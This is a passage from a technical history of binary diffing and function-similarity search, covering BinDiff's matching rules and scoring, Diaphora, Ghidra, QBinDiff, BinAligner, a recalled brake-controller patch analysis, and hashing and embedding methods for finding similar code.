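For blocks, which need a different triple from functions, they used three counts: the number of blocks on the shortest path from the function's entry to the block, the number on the shortest path from the block to an exit, and the number of calls the block makes. They reasoned that a small edit usually affects one region of a function. An edit above a given block should leave its distance to the exit unchanged, and an edit below it should leave its distance from the entry unchanged.

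An inserted block still shifts one of the distances for the blocks beyond it, so the selector corrects for this during propagation. It takes the difference between the triples of two blocks it has already matched and allows for the same difference when it compares their neighbours. For example, if every block behind the new check in `read` is one step farther from the entry, the selector allows for the extra step. Blocks can also match because they refer to the same string or call functions that the algorithm has already paired.

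Finally, the algorithm pairs the instructions within two matched blocks, using each instruction's distance from the start and end of its block. This matching is detailed enough to carry an analyst's comments from one disassembly to the other.

### The small primes product

The triple ignores the instructions, which are useful evidence for matching. Many blocks contain the same instructions in both versions but in a different order, and the small primes product is a quick way to recognize them.

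Each mnemonic gets its own small odd prime number, and the tool multiplies the primes for all the instructions in a block. Suppose `mov` is 3, `add` is 5, `cmp` is 7, `lea` is 11 and `sub` is 13:

| Version of the block | Mnemonics in order | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `mov`, `add`, `mov`, `lea`, `cmp` | 3 × 5 × 3 × 11 × 7 = 3,465 |
| Reordered by the compiler | `lea`, `mov`, `mov`, `add`, `cmp` | 11 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 3,465 |
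| `add` replaced by `sub` | `mov`, `sub`, `mov`, `lea`, `cmp` | 3 × 13 × 3 × 11 × 7 = 9,009 |

The order of multiplication doesn't change the product. Because every whole number has only one prime factorization, 3,465 can only come from two `mov`s and one each of `add`, `cmp` and `lea`. Dullien and Rolles calculated the product for whole functions as well as blocks.

The products soon become too large for a processor to handle in one step. Dullien and Rolles kept only the last 64 bits, which is the remainder after division by 2^64. This is fast, but two different sets of instructions can now leave the same remainder. They gave an upper bound on the chance of this for two random sequences of *n* instructions, where *m* is the number of mnemonics and *p* the largest prime in use:

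(pⁿ / 2^64 − 1) × (m − 1)! n! / (n + m − 1)!

From this they concluded that with 100 mnemonics the method is "definitely safe" for sequences shorter than 14 instructions. That claim is too strong, because the exact guarantee ends at seven instructions. The hundredth odd prime is 547, and 547^7 is just under 2^64, while 547^8 is far over it. For longer sequences the formula gives only an upper bound on a probability, which is about 0.63 at 13 instructions and useless at 14, where it rises above 1.

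The risk is probably still tiny in practice. Dullien and Rolles describe their bound as very rough. A product of odd primes is always odd, so there are 2^63 possible remainders. If these were about equally common, two different long blocks would have the same remainder roughly once in nine quintillion comparisons.

The small primes product ignores operands, including constants, which matters more. Short blocks also often have the same mnemonics by coincidence. In 2005, a user on the reverse-engineering forum OpenRCE wrote that the comparison was impressively accurate on Microsoft's updates but that the product could be difficult to use on other binaries.

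### Changes that leave the structure alone

If a programmer fixes an overflow by enlarging a buffer from 64 bytes to 128, the function keeps its blocks, edges, calls and mnemonics. A structural comparison will show it as unchanged, and an analyst who trusts the result will skip the repaired function. From his first talk on, Flake listed changed constants and buffer sizes as a weakness of his method, and he conceded that Sabin's was clearly better at detecting them. *Compare, Port, Navigate* (Flake 2005) also lists changes in whether a number can be negative as a weakness.

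Flake believed that security updates that change constants but not program flow were very rare, though he gave no count. He planned to add to each function's description the size of its stack frame (the memory it reserves for local variables) and the constant sizes it requests when reserving other memory. The same OpenRCE user advised against relying on the stack frame, because the vendor may have fixed the flaw by enlarging it.

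Flake also wrote that his method had practically no false alarms. In tests on many programs, he found that every matched pair marked as changed had really changed, unless the compiler had used heavy optimizations such as inlining complex functions. This claim doesn't cover functions without a match, which an analyst also has to consider. In his test on `msgsvc.dll`, before and after one security update, 34 of the 134 old functions had no match. It seems unlikely that the update altered or removed a quarter of the library's functions.

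Inlining is a problem because it changes the caller's triple. In a talk on the same method, Funnywei (2005) warned that it can lead to mismatches, and that nobody could prove they would not happen. Dullien and Rolles had built on the observation that a call graph stays largely the same even with a different compiler or processor. They acknowledged that this was already untrue for some modern compilers and left the matter for later study.

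The method also needs a disassembler that recovers the graphs correctly. The disassembler may not be able to tell where a call leads if the program looks up the address while running. Dullien and Rolles treated such calls as ordinary instructions. Flake argued that a call the disassembler can't resolve in one version will probably be unresolved in the other too, so the two graphs will have the same gaps. A whole group of functions may still become disconnected from the rest, and propagation will never reach it if no property produces a fixed point inside it. Because one error in recovering the graphs can spoil much of the analysis, Oh thought this dependence on good graphs was the main problem.

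### Bagle, H.323 and PCT

Dullien and Rolles reported three uses of the method. In one, they compared two variants of Bagle, a family of malicious programs. They had already analysed Bagle.W thoroughly, naming its functions and writing comments throughout, while the disassembly of Bagle.X was unannotated. The comparison took less than 30 seconds. It matched all but six functions of Bagle.X, and only three of the matched functions had changed significantly. All but 10 of the 1,524 comments in the matched functions carried over. That left the analyst nine functions to look at, six of them very small. The paper does not give the total number of functions, so the share of the work saved is unknown, but it must have been large.

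Saving work this way matters most when an opponent can produce new versions with little effort. A malware author can change a few lines and recompile in minutes, and without such a tool the analyst has to start again. Flake made the same point about software companies, which hoped that attackers would need a long time to work out what an update had repaired.

In early 2004 the British infrastructure security centre NISCC published a warning about flaws in many programs that handle H.323, a protocol for calls and video conferences. The flaws were in the code that decoded ASN.1, a format for structured data. Microsoft fixed its ISA Server product but gave no details. Dullien and Rolles compared the library `H323ASN1.DLL` before and after the update and found that 8 of its 1,655 functions had changed, or about 0.5%. The comparison took less than five minutes of computing, and the whole analysis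 took less than three hours.

Some of the changes limited how many items the program would decode from incoming data. Others checked a number before the program passed it to a function in a different library, which used it to calculate how much memory to reserve. Microsoft left the library function itself unchanged, so any other program that called it would need its own check. Dullien and Rolles searched Windows for other programs that called the function and found two that lacked the check, the system's H.323 multimedia component and the conferencing program NetMeeting. Microsoft fixed both a few months later. Until then, anyone who could compare binaries could have learned of both flaws from the update, and Dullien and Rolles concluded that an incomplete fix can do more harm than good.

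The 2004 paper gives different counts of the changes in this library, and they show why the algorithm needed improving. Requiring identical triples left 11 functions in the old version and 8 in the new one without partners. Flake found by hand that three of the old functions matched three of the new ones, apart from an added check. The largest had gone from (22, 40, 21) to (26, 46, 21), and another from (14, 24, 12) to (19, 32, 12). Among the unmatched functions he lists, the nearest-triple rule of 2005 would have paired both correctly, but the second only narrowly, since its correct partner was at a distance of 9.4 and the next candidate at 10.2. Five of the eight unmatched functions in the new version had the same triple, (8, 12, 2), so the selector would have needed some other property to tell them apart.

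The last case was an April 2004 update to `SCHANNEL.DLL`, the Windows library for encrypted connections. Microsoft had disclosed only that the flaw was serious and lay in the code for PCT, an obsolete protocol. More than 20 functions had changed, but only one had a name that suggested PCT. Its old version joined a string to a transformed copy of itself without checking the length, and the new version made sure the result had at most 32 characters. Finding and understanding the flaw took less than 30 minutes according to both papers, or under an hour from receiving the patch according to Flake's later slides. Many organizations waited much longer, one or two weeks, before installing updates, which Dullien and Rolles called highly dangerous.

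These results are enough to disprove the belief that analyzing a security update takes too long to be a threat, because that takes only one quick success. They are much weaker evidence of how the method performs in general. The researchers chose the cases, analyzed them with their own tool, and did not time anyone working without it. In both Windows cases, they knew from public warnings which part of the program to look at, and in the PCT case a function's name led them to the right one out of more than 20. The repairs they describe in detail were added checks, which create new blocks and edges, so none of the cases tested whether the tool would miss a repair that changed only a constant.

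The papers also don't report how many of the matched pairs were wrong. In the Bagle comparison, a function matched to the wrong partner could have received another function's name and comments and appeared to be fully analyzed. To count such errors, researchers need programs whose correct matches they already know, and Bourquin and colleagues wrote in 2013 that earlier tests of accuracy had used at most a few examples.

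## How diffing tools score a match, and what they miss, 2006–2026

The 2005 algorithm became part of BinDiff, a commercial tool from Dullien's company zynamics. Google later bought the company, and BinDiff has been open source since version 8. Quarkslab's *Bindiff* calls it one of the oldest and most widely used tools of its kind. BinDiff still starts from pairs that are almost certain and works outward through the call graph. It now tries a long list of rules, roughly from strict to loose, instead of accepting the nearest candidate, and scores each match partly by the rule that produced it.

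### From identical bytes to the order of calls

zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* describes the rules and rates the matches that each one produces. These are the main ones:

| Rule | What the two functions must share | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Byte hash | every byte | very good |
| Name hash | a real name, not one made up by the disassembler | very good |
| MD index | the shape of the control-flow graph | good |
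| Prime signature | the same mnemonics, in any order | good |
| Call-graph MD index | the same position in the call graph | good |
| String references | the same text strings | medium |
| Relaxed MD index | a similar shape, ignoring how deep each block lies | medium |
| Address sequence | the same place in a list sorted by address | poor |
| Loop count | the number of loops | poor |
| Call sequence | the same place among the calls of a matched caller | very poor |

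BinDiff applies a rule that gives each function in both programs a value. If a value occurs exactly once in each program, BinDiff pairs the two functions. If a value has no counterpart in the other program, the function stays unmatched for now. If several functions in both programs share a value, BinDiff "drills down" by applying the next rule to those functions alone, then the next, until it finds a unique pair or runs out of rules.

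Suppose each version of a program has six small functions of the same shape, one of which refers to the text "disk full". The drill-down can pair that one by its string. BinDiff may then pair the other five in order of address, which it allows only if both groups are the same size and their shapes agree. This usually works because compilers tend to keep functions in order. But if a programmer deleted the first of the five and added an unrelated function of the same shape at the end, the groups are still the same size and all five pairs will be wrong.

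After each new match, BinDiff looks for further pairs among the callers and callees, then matches the basic blocks inside the two functions, and then the functions that those blocks call. When it finds no more matches this way, it applies the next rule to the remaining functions. It matches blocks using similar rules, the last of which pairs two blocks if each is the only unmatched neighbour of a matched block, "with no regard of their content". BinDiff rates such a match as very weak.

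### The MD index

The MD index condenses the shape of a graph into one number. Dullien and his colleagues published it in 2010. It takes every edge of the graph, from a source block *s* to a destination block *d*, and adds up one term for each:

MD = Σ 1 / √( t(s) + √2·in(s) + √3·out(s) + √5·in(d) + √7·out(d) )

Here t(s) is the level of the source block, counted from the function's entry, and "in" and "out" are the numbers of edges that enter and leave a block. Because the five values are whole numbers and the formula combines them using square roots of different primes, two edges contribute the same term only if all five values match.

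The old triple could not tell apart two small functions that each have four blocks, four edges and no calls. The first contains an ordinary if/else, where block A leads to B or C, and both lead to D. The second returns one value if two conditions hold and a different value otherwise. Its block A tests the first condition and leads to B or D, and B tests the second condition and leads to C or D.

| If/else | Under the root | Term | Two conditions | Under the root | Term |
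|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 8.35 | 0.346 | A→B | 10.99 | 0.302 |
| A→C | 8.35 | 0.346 | A→D | 7.94 | 0.355 |
| B→D | 8.62 | 0.341 | B→C | 8.11 | 0.351 |
| C→D | 8.62 | 0.341 | B→D | 10.35 | 0.311 |
| **MD index** | | **1.37** | | | **1.32** |

For the edge A→B in the if/else, A is at level 0 with no incoming edges and two outgoing edges, and B has one incoming and one outgoing edge. The sum is 2√3 + √5 + √7, or 8.35, and one divided by its square root is 0.346.

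Two differently wired graphs have the same index if their edges have the same five numbers. The index also contains no information about instructions. Adding one check changes the index of the whole function, so a repaired function usually won't match under this rule, and BinDiff has to match it by its name, its strings or its place in the call graph.

### Similarity and confidence

BinDiff gives every matched pair of functions a confidence score and a similarity score, each between 0 and 1. Confidence is an average of how good the rules behind the match are, adjusted so that a few weak matches barely lower the score of an otherwise well-matched function, and a few strong ones can't make up for an otherwise poor match. Similarity measures how alike the two functions are. According to zynamics, about 50% of it comes from the difference between the two MD indices, 25% from the share of matched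 edges, 15% from the share of matched blocks and 10% from the share of matched instructions. BinDiff then multiplies the sum by the confidence.

The invented function `read`, which grew from 12 blocks to 13 when its programmer added a length check, can serve as an example. Suppose that 12 of its 13 blocks, 16 of its 19 edges and 57 of its 60 instructions have partners, that its MD index is 8% off, so that this part counts as 0.92, and that the confidence is 0.95:

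(0.50 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 16/19 + 0.15 × 12/13 + 0.10 × 57/60) × 0.95 = 0.904 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

A low similarity score in BinDiff can mean that the function changed a lot or that the match is uncertain, and the analyst has to check the confidence score to tell which.

BinDiff also scores the whole program, with different weights: 35% for edges, 25% for blocks, 20% for the MD index of the call graph, and 10% each for functions and instructions. It leaves library functions out of these counts, because two programs that share only a runtime library would otherwise look alike. If each had 50 functions of its own and the same 950 library functions, about as many as Plohmann found in an empty Windows program, 95% of the functions would match.

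BinDiff can leave out of its score only functions already flagged as library code, so a library that the disassembler fails to recognize still inflates the score. Leaving out library functions also means that the whole-program score should hardly change when an update only repairs a flaw in a statically linked library, although that fix may be what the analyst is looking for.

### A repair that BinDiff finds

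The manual demonstrates the tool on MS08-063, a 2008 Microsoft update that fixed a flaw in the Windows code for SMB, a file-sharing protocol. A logged-in attacker could exploit the flaw with a specially made file name to run code on the machine. zynamics compares the driver `srv.sys` before and after the update and sorts the matched functions by similarity, and three of them score below 1.

The one that the manual examines is `SrvIssueQueryDirectoryRequest`. BinDiff draws its control-flow graph with matching blocks in green, changed blocks in yellow and blocks without a partner in red. Two small new blocks call `RtlUlongSub`, a function that subtracts one number from another and makes sure that the result doesn't fall below zero. The old version subtracted without checking:

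```
index = (arg_8 - shortval - 8) & 0xFFFFFFFC
copy shortval bytes to destination[index + 8]
```

The last part of the first line rounds down to a multiple of four. If `arg_8` is 16 and `shortval` is 20, the index is −12, and the program starts copying four bytes before the beginning of the destination. An attacker who controls the two numbers can overwrite the memory there.

This is a favourable case for BinDiff because the repair added blocks and calls, and the functions could be matched by name. Three functions is a short list to read, but the manual doesn't give the total number in `srv.sys`, so it is unclear what share of the reading the analyst avoided.

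### A repair that scores 1.0

A fix that only lowers a limit, for instance by changing `cmp eax, 128` to `cmp eax, 64`, is a kind of change that Flake had already said his method misses. Every part of BinDiff's similarity score is at its maximum, and the final score is 1.0 if a strong rule matched the two functions.

zynamics states the limitation openly: instructions count as equal if their mnemonics match, even if their operands, constants and addresses differ. BinDiff's list of results has a column of letters for the kinds of change in a function, such as G for its graph and C for its calls. The letter O stands for operands, and the manual for version 8 says "not yet implemented". Yet the same manual tells readers that the functions changed by a patch will score below 1. Anyone who follows that advice will skip the repaired function. BinDiff's side-by-side view would show the new constant,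 but only to an analyst who had some other reason to open it.

Recompiling a program shifts its addresses and offsets, and ignoring operands keeps those shifts out of the results. But a changed limit is hard to tell from a moved address, because both are just numbers in an instruction.

Diaphora, a free plugin for IDA that Joxean Koret released in 2015, uses more of this information. Koret's *Plugin focus: Diaphora* lists text strings and uncommon numbers among the features it extracts. It can also compare pseudo-code, the approximate C that a decompiler reconstructs from the instructions. Pseudo-code normally shows a changed limit but usually not that a function has moved. In Koret's example, a 2020 update to Microsoft's JScript engine, Diaphora listed two functions as partial matches. One had a single reversed condition, and the other now read a different registry key, a named Windows setting.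 BinDiff would also detect the reversed condition, because the mnemonic changed from `jz` to `jnz`, but its score would not have reflected the new registry key if that was the only change in the other function.

Diaphora's sensitivity is less useful when the two programs come from different builds. Koret compiled the database engine SQLite himself and compared it with `sqldiff`, an Ubuntu Linux program that contains the same engine. Only 237 functions had a perfect score, while almost 1,000 were partial matches. Partial matches are good enough for copying names, and after a brief look Koret accepted those scoring 0.6 or higher, but someone looking for a repair would have a long list to check.

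Ghidra's Version Tracking takes a third approach and runs several comparisons, called correlators, one after another. According to *Version Tracking Program Correlators*, one requires identical bytes, another masks the operands, and another compares only mnemonics. All three report a similarity of 1.0, so an analyst can't tell from the score alone whether a constant changed. The correlator's name is more informative. According to Ghidra's *VT Tool*, the automatic mode compares bytes before masked instructions, so a function that matches only in the second comparison probably differs somewhere in its operands, though the difference may be only a moved address.

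The automatic mode starts by matching names, which makes the score even easier to misread. Two functions with the same unique name get a similarity of 1.0, even if a programmer has completely rewritten one of them. ghidriff's *Binary Similarity BSIM* describes a newer correlator, added in Ghidra 11.0, that scores functions by the control flow and data flow the decompiler finds in them.

### Matching all the functions at once

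BinDiff commits to matches one pair at a time, and each pair affects where it searches for the next. Mengin and Rossi (2021), in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation*, argue that this can produce pairs that fit their neighbours even when another set of pairs would be better for the program as a whole. Their tool, QBinDiff, searches for the best complete set of pairs.

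To define "best", they start from the edits that turn one call graph into the other: changing, deleting or inserting functions and calls, each at a cost. They prove that finding the cheapest series of edits is equivalent to a known problem called network alignment. With their default costs, it comes down to maximizing

α × (total similarity of the paired functions) + (1 − α) × (number of calls preserved)

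where no function may have more than one partner. A call is preserved if the partners of the caller and the callee also call each other. With α = 1, only the content of the functions counts, and with α = 0 only the calls do. Mengin and Rossi use 0.75.

In the invented message program, `trim` and `pad` had identical triples, and so did their possible partners `f1` and `f5`. Even if their contents are otherwise equally similar, QBinDiff can choose correctly without first matching `read` and `save`. Pairing `trim` with `f5` and `pad` with `f1` preserves the calls from `read` and `save`, which adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the total, while the opposite pairing preserves neither call.

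Finding the exact optimum takes too long for programs with more than about a hundred functions. QBinDiff approximates it with belief propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the weight of each possible pair based on the pairs that conflict with it or are linked to it by a call. For large programs, it first discards the least likely pairs, which made up 90% of all possible pairs for OpenSSL.

Mengin and Rossi tested the tool on 817 pairs of versions of three open-source libraries. They worked out the correct matches between successive versions by hand, from source code, change logs and names, and chained these together for versions further apart. Precision is the share of a tool's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct matches that it finds:

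| Library | Average functions | QBinDiff precision / recall | BinDiff precision / recall | Time, QBinDiff / BinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 153 | 0.955 / 0.995 | 0.943 / 0.975 | 3 s / 1 s |
| Libsodium | 589 | 0.722 / 0.880 | 0.752 / 0.869 | 20 s / 1 s |
| OpenSSL | 3,473 | 0.605 / 0.783 | 0.572 / 0.681 | 302 s / 4 s |

QBinDiff found about ten percentage points more of the correct matches in OpenSSL than BinDiff did, but took nearly 80 times as long. BinDiff was more precise on Libsodium. One reason is that Mengin and Rossi configured QBinDiff to pair as many functions as it can, even when some have no real counterpart. On average, only 72% of OpenSSL's functions carried over between the versions compared, which meant that many of the forced pairs had to be wrong. For copying names between distant versions, the higher recall may outweigh these errors. In a security update, however,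 an unmatched function is itself a clue, and a forced match can hide it.

Some matches counted as errors may be correct. Libsodium's developers had split several functions into a thin wrapper that kept the old name and a core function that did the work. The answer key paired the old function with the wrapper, but an analyst would probably prefer the core.

When the two versions were close, all the methods did almost equally well, so the global search helps less with ordinary patches. For distant versions, the global search mattered more than how the tool measured similarity between functions. Taking calls into account raised recall on OpenSSL from 0.670 to 0.783 with QBinDiff's simple features, and from 0.467 to 0.685 with a more elaborate, learned measure, which was still lower than with the simple features. Mengin's doctoral thesis, *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem* (2021),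 draws the same conclusion about the importance of the matching strategy.

None of this removes the operand problem. The version Mengin and Rossi tested sorts operands into 13 classes and counts them, so replacing one ordinary constant with another should not change the counts. According to Quarkslab's *Similarity computation*, users of the current version can choose and weight the features, including some modelled on Diaphora's.

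### When the compiler changes too

All the programs in that test came from the same compiler with the same settings. A different compiler can split one block into several or merge several into one, which leaves no correct way to pair single blocks. *BINALIGNER* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) matches groups of connected blocks instead. It starts from two functions that have already been matched and looks for the regions that come from the same lines of source code.

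BinAligner distinguishes "anchor" blocks, where paths begin, end, divide or meet, from "chain" blocks, which have one edge in and one out. It pairs anchors, one from each binary, that have the same numbers of incoming and outgoing edges, then grows a region from each to further anchors, including any chain blocks in between. The regions can still match if one compiler produced three blocks in a row where another produced one. A neural network then compares the regions using seven simple properties of each block that don't depend on the processor's instruction set, such as how many calls and arithmetic instructions it contains.

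The tests used three collections of standard Unix tools and measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. When comparing GCC builds with Clang builds, BinAligner scored 0.88 to 0.93, close to the best rival's 0.89. When comparing builds for Intel-type and ARM processors, it scored 0.96 to 0.99, while no rival reached 0.5. But both tests used code compiled without optimization, which is unusual in released software. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the processor comparison on a newer version of one collection, using a newer compiler at the highest optimization level, BinAligner's score fell to 0.79 and the best rival scored 0.29.

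BinAligner's margin over its rivals should be treated with some caution. The comparison left out BinDiff, and the researchers had adapted several of the rival tools to the task. Their measure counts a block as correctly aligned if it lies in an aligned region and has a counterpart anywhere in the other function, even outside the region the tool paired it with. That favours methods that build large regions. BinAligner also accepts regions as matching above a similarity of 0.7, which helps it find the same code in a different build, but a matched region could easily contain a small repair.

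### A recalled brake controller

In late 2024, three North American truck makers recalled vehicles with the Bendix EC80, a controller for anti-lock brakes and stability control. Electrical noise on the power line between tractor and trailer, which also carries data, could corrupt the controller's memory and take it offline. The recall called for a software update to an estimated 450,000 units. *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (Gardiner, 2026) compares the software from before and after the update on three controllers, one from each truck maker, to find what had changed.

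A byte-by-byte comparison showed differences almost everywhere. The update had removed functions, so the linker had moved the remaining ones to lower addresses and changed the references between them. The comparison also showed that the amount of padding had grown, which suggested that code was missing, but it could not show which code.

Gardiner had to find the functions before he could compare them, and this seems to have been most of the work. The controller's chip can access only part of its memory at a time, and many calls depend on addresses that it looks up while running. IDA could not follow the program from its startup code into the main application. Gardiner read the memory of a running controller, searched for tables of function addresses and wrote scripts to resolve the calls. The functions he found covered 60% to 80% of the changed bytes in the main part of the application. The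 rest may be data or padding, but may also include code that no tool compared.

BinDiff then produced some false matches. It paired the function that handles one serial port with the function that handles another, for instance. Gardiner switched to QBinDiff and fixed certain pairs in advance. These were the interrupt handlers, which the chip runs when something happens, such as the arrival of data. A table in the software lists them by purpose, so their partners were known. He then sorted the functions by similarity and confidence:

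| Category | Criterion | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | similarity 1.0 | 1,109 | 1,100 | 1,031 |
| Modified | similarity below 1.0, confidence at least 0.95 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Deleted | only in the old version | 104 | 127 | 123 |
| New | only in the new version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | confidence below 0.95 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

Gardiner's figure of over 98% unchanged functions covers only those he matched with confidence. Of all the functions found in the old software, 87–90% were unchanged. That left only 115 to 139 modified or deleted functions to read on each of the three controllers, including 87 deleted functions common to all three.

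Most of the modified functions had only lost their calls to deleted ones. The deleted functions had processed many kinds of messages arriving over the power line, of which a tractor's brake controller needs only a few, mainly for the trailer's warning light. The old code had serious flaws, including one that let an attacker run code on the controller, which Gardiner confirmed in a bench test. Another let an attacker crash the controller, and a password built into the software let anyone who knew it disable traction control. Earlier research had shown that attackers can send signals to this power line by radio. In tests on moving trucks, the crashes disabled the anti-lock brakes until someone disconnected the battery. The recall had presented the update as protection against noise, and the flaws had no entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

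Deleted functions are the easiest kind of change for a structural comparison to find, so finding them does little to show that the functions marked unchanged were really the same. The comparison could have missed a new limit or timing value in one of those functions. A simple script that sent malformed messages to the controller also found two of the crashes, without any reverse engineering. By the time of the paper, about 310,000 units had received the update and some 140,000 were still running the old code.

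## Searching for similar functions, from hashes to embeddings, 2012–2024

Binary diffing compares two programs that an analyst already knows are related. Often, though, the analyst has only one function and needs to search for similar ones, either to find other products that may contain the same vulnerable code or to identify an unnamed function that somebody may already have analysed. The search may have to cover millions of functions, and the matches may have been compiled with a different compiler or even for a different processor.

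Dullien (2018), in *Helping researchers find 0ld days*, called the tools available for this "exceptionally poor". Analysts mostly searched for text strings known from the library or made educated guesses. They sometimes used BinDiff, which Dullien said was designed for a very different purpose.

### Why the search needs short codes

Marcelli and colleagues explain that comparing a function with every stored function in turn, which they call direct comparison, does not scale. *CEBin* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for one comparison network that work out at about 0.04 seconds per pair. At that rate, looking up one function among four million would take almost two days, and a new program may have thousands of functions to look up.

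The alternative is to reduce each function to a short code of fixed length. A tool calculates the codes for the whole collection once and stores them. For each new function, it calculates a code and looks for the closest stored ones, which is much faster than comparing the functions themselves. Similar functions need to have similar codes, which rules out the exact hashes that Lumina and Function ID use. A hash that changes only a little when its input does is called a fuzzy hash.

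Fuzzy hashes of whole files already existed, but they work poorly on programs. *Beyond Precision and Recall*, a study of four popular ones, found that details of the compilation process could reduce the measured similarity to zero. Hashing each function separately limits this problem, because a change in one function doesn't affect the hashes of the others.

### FCatalog: hashing raw bytes

FCatalog, an IDA plugin with a separate server, finds similar functions by comparing their raw bytes. xorpd (2015), in *FCatalog Client (IDA Plugin)*, describes it as a tool for searching a large database quickly. FCatalog uses the MinHash algorithm, which treats its input as a set of small pieces.

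MinHash applies many different hash functions to every piece of a function and keeps only the smallest result from each hash function. Each piece that occurs in at least one of two functions is equally likely to give the smallest result under any one hash function. If half of these pieces occur in both functions, the two smallest results will therefore agree about half the time. The share of smallest results that agree estimates the share of pieces in common.

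The 14-byte function `sumstore` shows how this works and why it is weak on short functions. If the pieces are overlapping runs of four bytes, `sumstore` has 11 of them. If the linker moves `plus` and all four bytes of the distance in the call change, the seven runs that include any of those bytes change too, and four stay the same. The two versions then share four of their 18 distinct runs, a similarity of 22%. In a 200-byte function with one such call, the same change would leave a similarity of 93%.

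FCatalog therefore tolerates small local changes in long functions, and the position of a run of bytes within a function doesn't affect the hash. FCatalog cannot match functions compiled for different processors.

### FunctionSimSearch: hashing features of the code

Dullien's own tool, FunctionSimSearch, replaces the bytes with features that are more likely to survive recompilation. These are graphlets (small connected pieces of the control-flow graph), short sequences of mnemonics, and large constants not divisible by 4. Excluding multiples of 4 presumably keeps out many addresses and offsets. The tool ignores registers, strings and the layout of data structures.

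To turn the features into one code, FunctionSimSearch uses SimHash, an algorithm that Moses Charikar introduced and that people first used to find duplicate web pages. Each feature gets its own fixed, random-looking code of 128 bits. For every bit position, the tool adds 1 for each feature with a 1 there and subtracts 1 for each feature with a 0. The final hash has a 1 wherever the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. With five features and only eight bits, it might look like this:

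| Feature | Code |
|---|---|
| a block that leads to two others | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| `push`, `mov`, `cmp` | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| `cmp`, `jle`, `mov` | 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 |
| the constant 4919 | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
| `add`, `pop`, `ret` | 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| **Totals** | +3 +1 +1 +3 −3 −1 +1 −3 |
| **Hash** | 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 |

Suppose another compiler uses `lea` instead of `add`, and the sequence `lea`, `pop`, `ret` has the code 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1. The totals become +1 +1 −1 +5 −1 −3 +1 −1, and the hash becomes 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. Only the third bit has flipped. Replacing one feature changes a total by at most 2, so only bits whose totals were close to zero can flip. The more features change, the more bits flip, so the number of differing bits roughly measures how different the two sets are. A processor can count the differing bits between two 128-bit hashes in four instructions.

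FunctionSimSearch also has an index, so it doesn't have to compare the new hash with every stored one. The index uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items into buckets so that similar items are more likely than dissimilar ones to share a bucket. (SimHash belongs to the same family of methods.) Here, a bucket holds all the hashes that agree on eight chosen bits. If two hashes differ in 10 of their 128 bits, they have about a 51% chance of agreeing on eight bits picked at random. For two unrelated hashes, which differ in about 64 bits, the chance is 0.3%. The tool builds several sets of buckets, each with a different choice of bits. With ten sets, a search would find the close match 99.9% of the time and look at only about 3% of the unrelated hashes.

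In practice the index was mostly unnecessary, because most of the efficiency comes from the short codes. Dullien found that a small program could compare a query with each of hundreds of millions of hashes on a single processor core. The index would help only with much larger collections, which he doubted many people had.

Dullien tried the tool on `mpengine.dll`, part of Microsoft's antivirus software, which contains a modified copy of the UnRAR decompression program. The tool recognized one large function with 106 of 128 bits matching, even though the compiler had rearranged much of the control-flow graph. In the libraries of a Windows 10 installation, it also found a heavily modified copy of version 3.9.5 of the image library libtiff inside `WindowsCodecs.dll`. But false matches can score as high as correct ones. In `mpengine.dll`, a correct match for a memory-copying function and a false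 match for a function that compares two time values both had 125 matching bits. The falsely matched functions had in common only that each checked several fields of a structure and returned true or false.

Dullien estimated that the tool could reliably find only about 40% of the cases he cared about. He also guessed that searching for distinctive strings would work best for more than 90% of statically linked libraries, since compilers rarely change strings. Fuzzy hashing is more useful when a programmer has copied a piece of code that contains no such string.

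### Learning which differences to ignore

The simplest form of SimHash weights every feature equally, although an unusual constant is much more useful for identifying a function than the standard instructions at its start. Dullien had a program adjust the weights using pairs of functions that should be close and pairs that should be far apart. After several days of computing, unrelated functions were on average almost 25 bits farther apart than related ones, up from a little over 10. For functions with no version in the training data, the gap grew only from 11.4 to 12.8 bits, so the program had mostly learned about particular functions and very little about compilers in general.

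Neural networks can learn more complicated rules than a weight for each feature. They turn a function into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Training adjusts the network until related functions have arrows pointing in nearly the same direction. A common measure of how far two arrows differ in direction is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

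Many of these networks learn from triplets. A triplet consists of an anchor function, a positive example compiled from the same source, and a negative example compiled from different source. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

max( d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin, 0 )

where d is the distance between two embeddings. Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers each. The anchor is (1, 0), the positive is (0.8, 0.6) and the negative is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine distances are 0.2 to the positive and 0.4 to the negative. With a margin of 0.25, the loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.05. The positive is already closer, but not by the full margin, so training still moves the embeddings a little. If the negative were at a distance of 0.45 or more, the loss would be zero and this triplet would teach the network nothing.

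Most random triplets soon become that easy, so Saul, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?*, prefer triplets like the one above, in which the negative is farther away than the positive but still within the margin. They generally avoid negatives closer than the positive. Avoiding them also gives some protection against wrong labels, since a "negative" at almost no distance may be the same function under a different label.

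Such a network learns, without explicit rules, to ignore whatever varies among the positive examples, such as the choice of register. What it learns therefore depends heavily on which functions the researchers label as the same. A shared name isn't enough, because almost every program has its own `main`. Saul and colleagues accept a shared name across different programs if the function never exceeds 25 bytes, if the name has at least 100 characters, or if the function's size hardly varies. They chose these thresholds by inspecting samples.

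### Networks that read graphs

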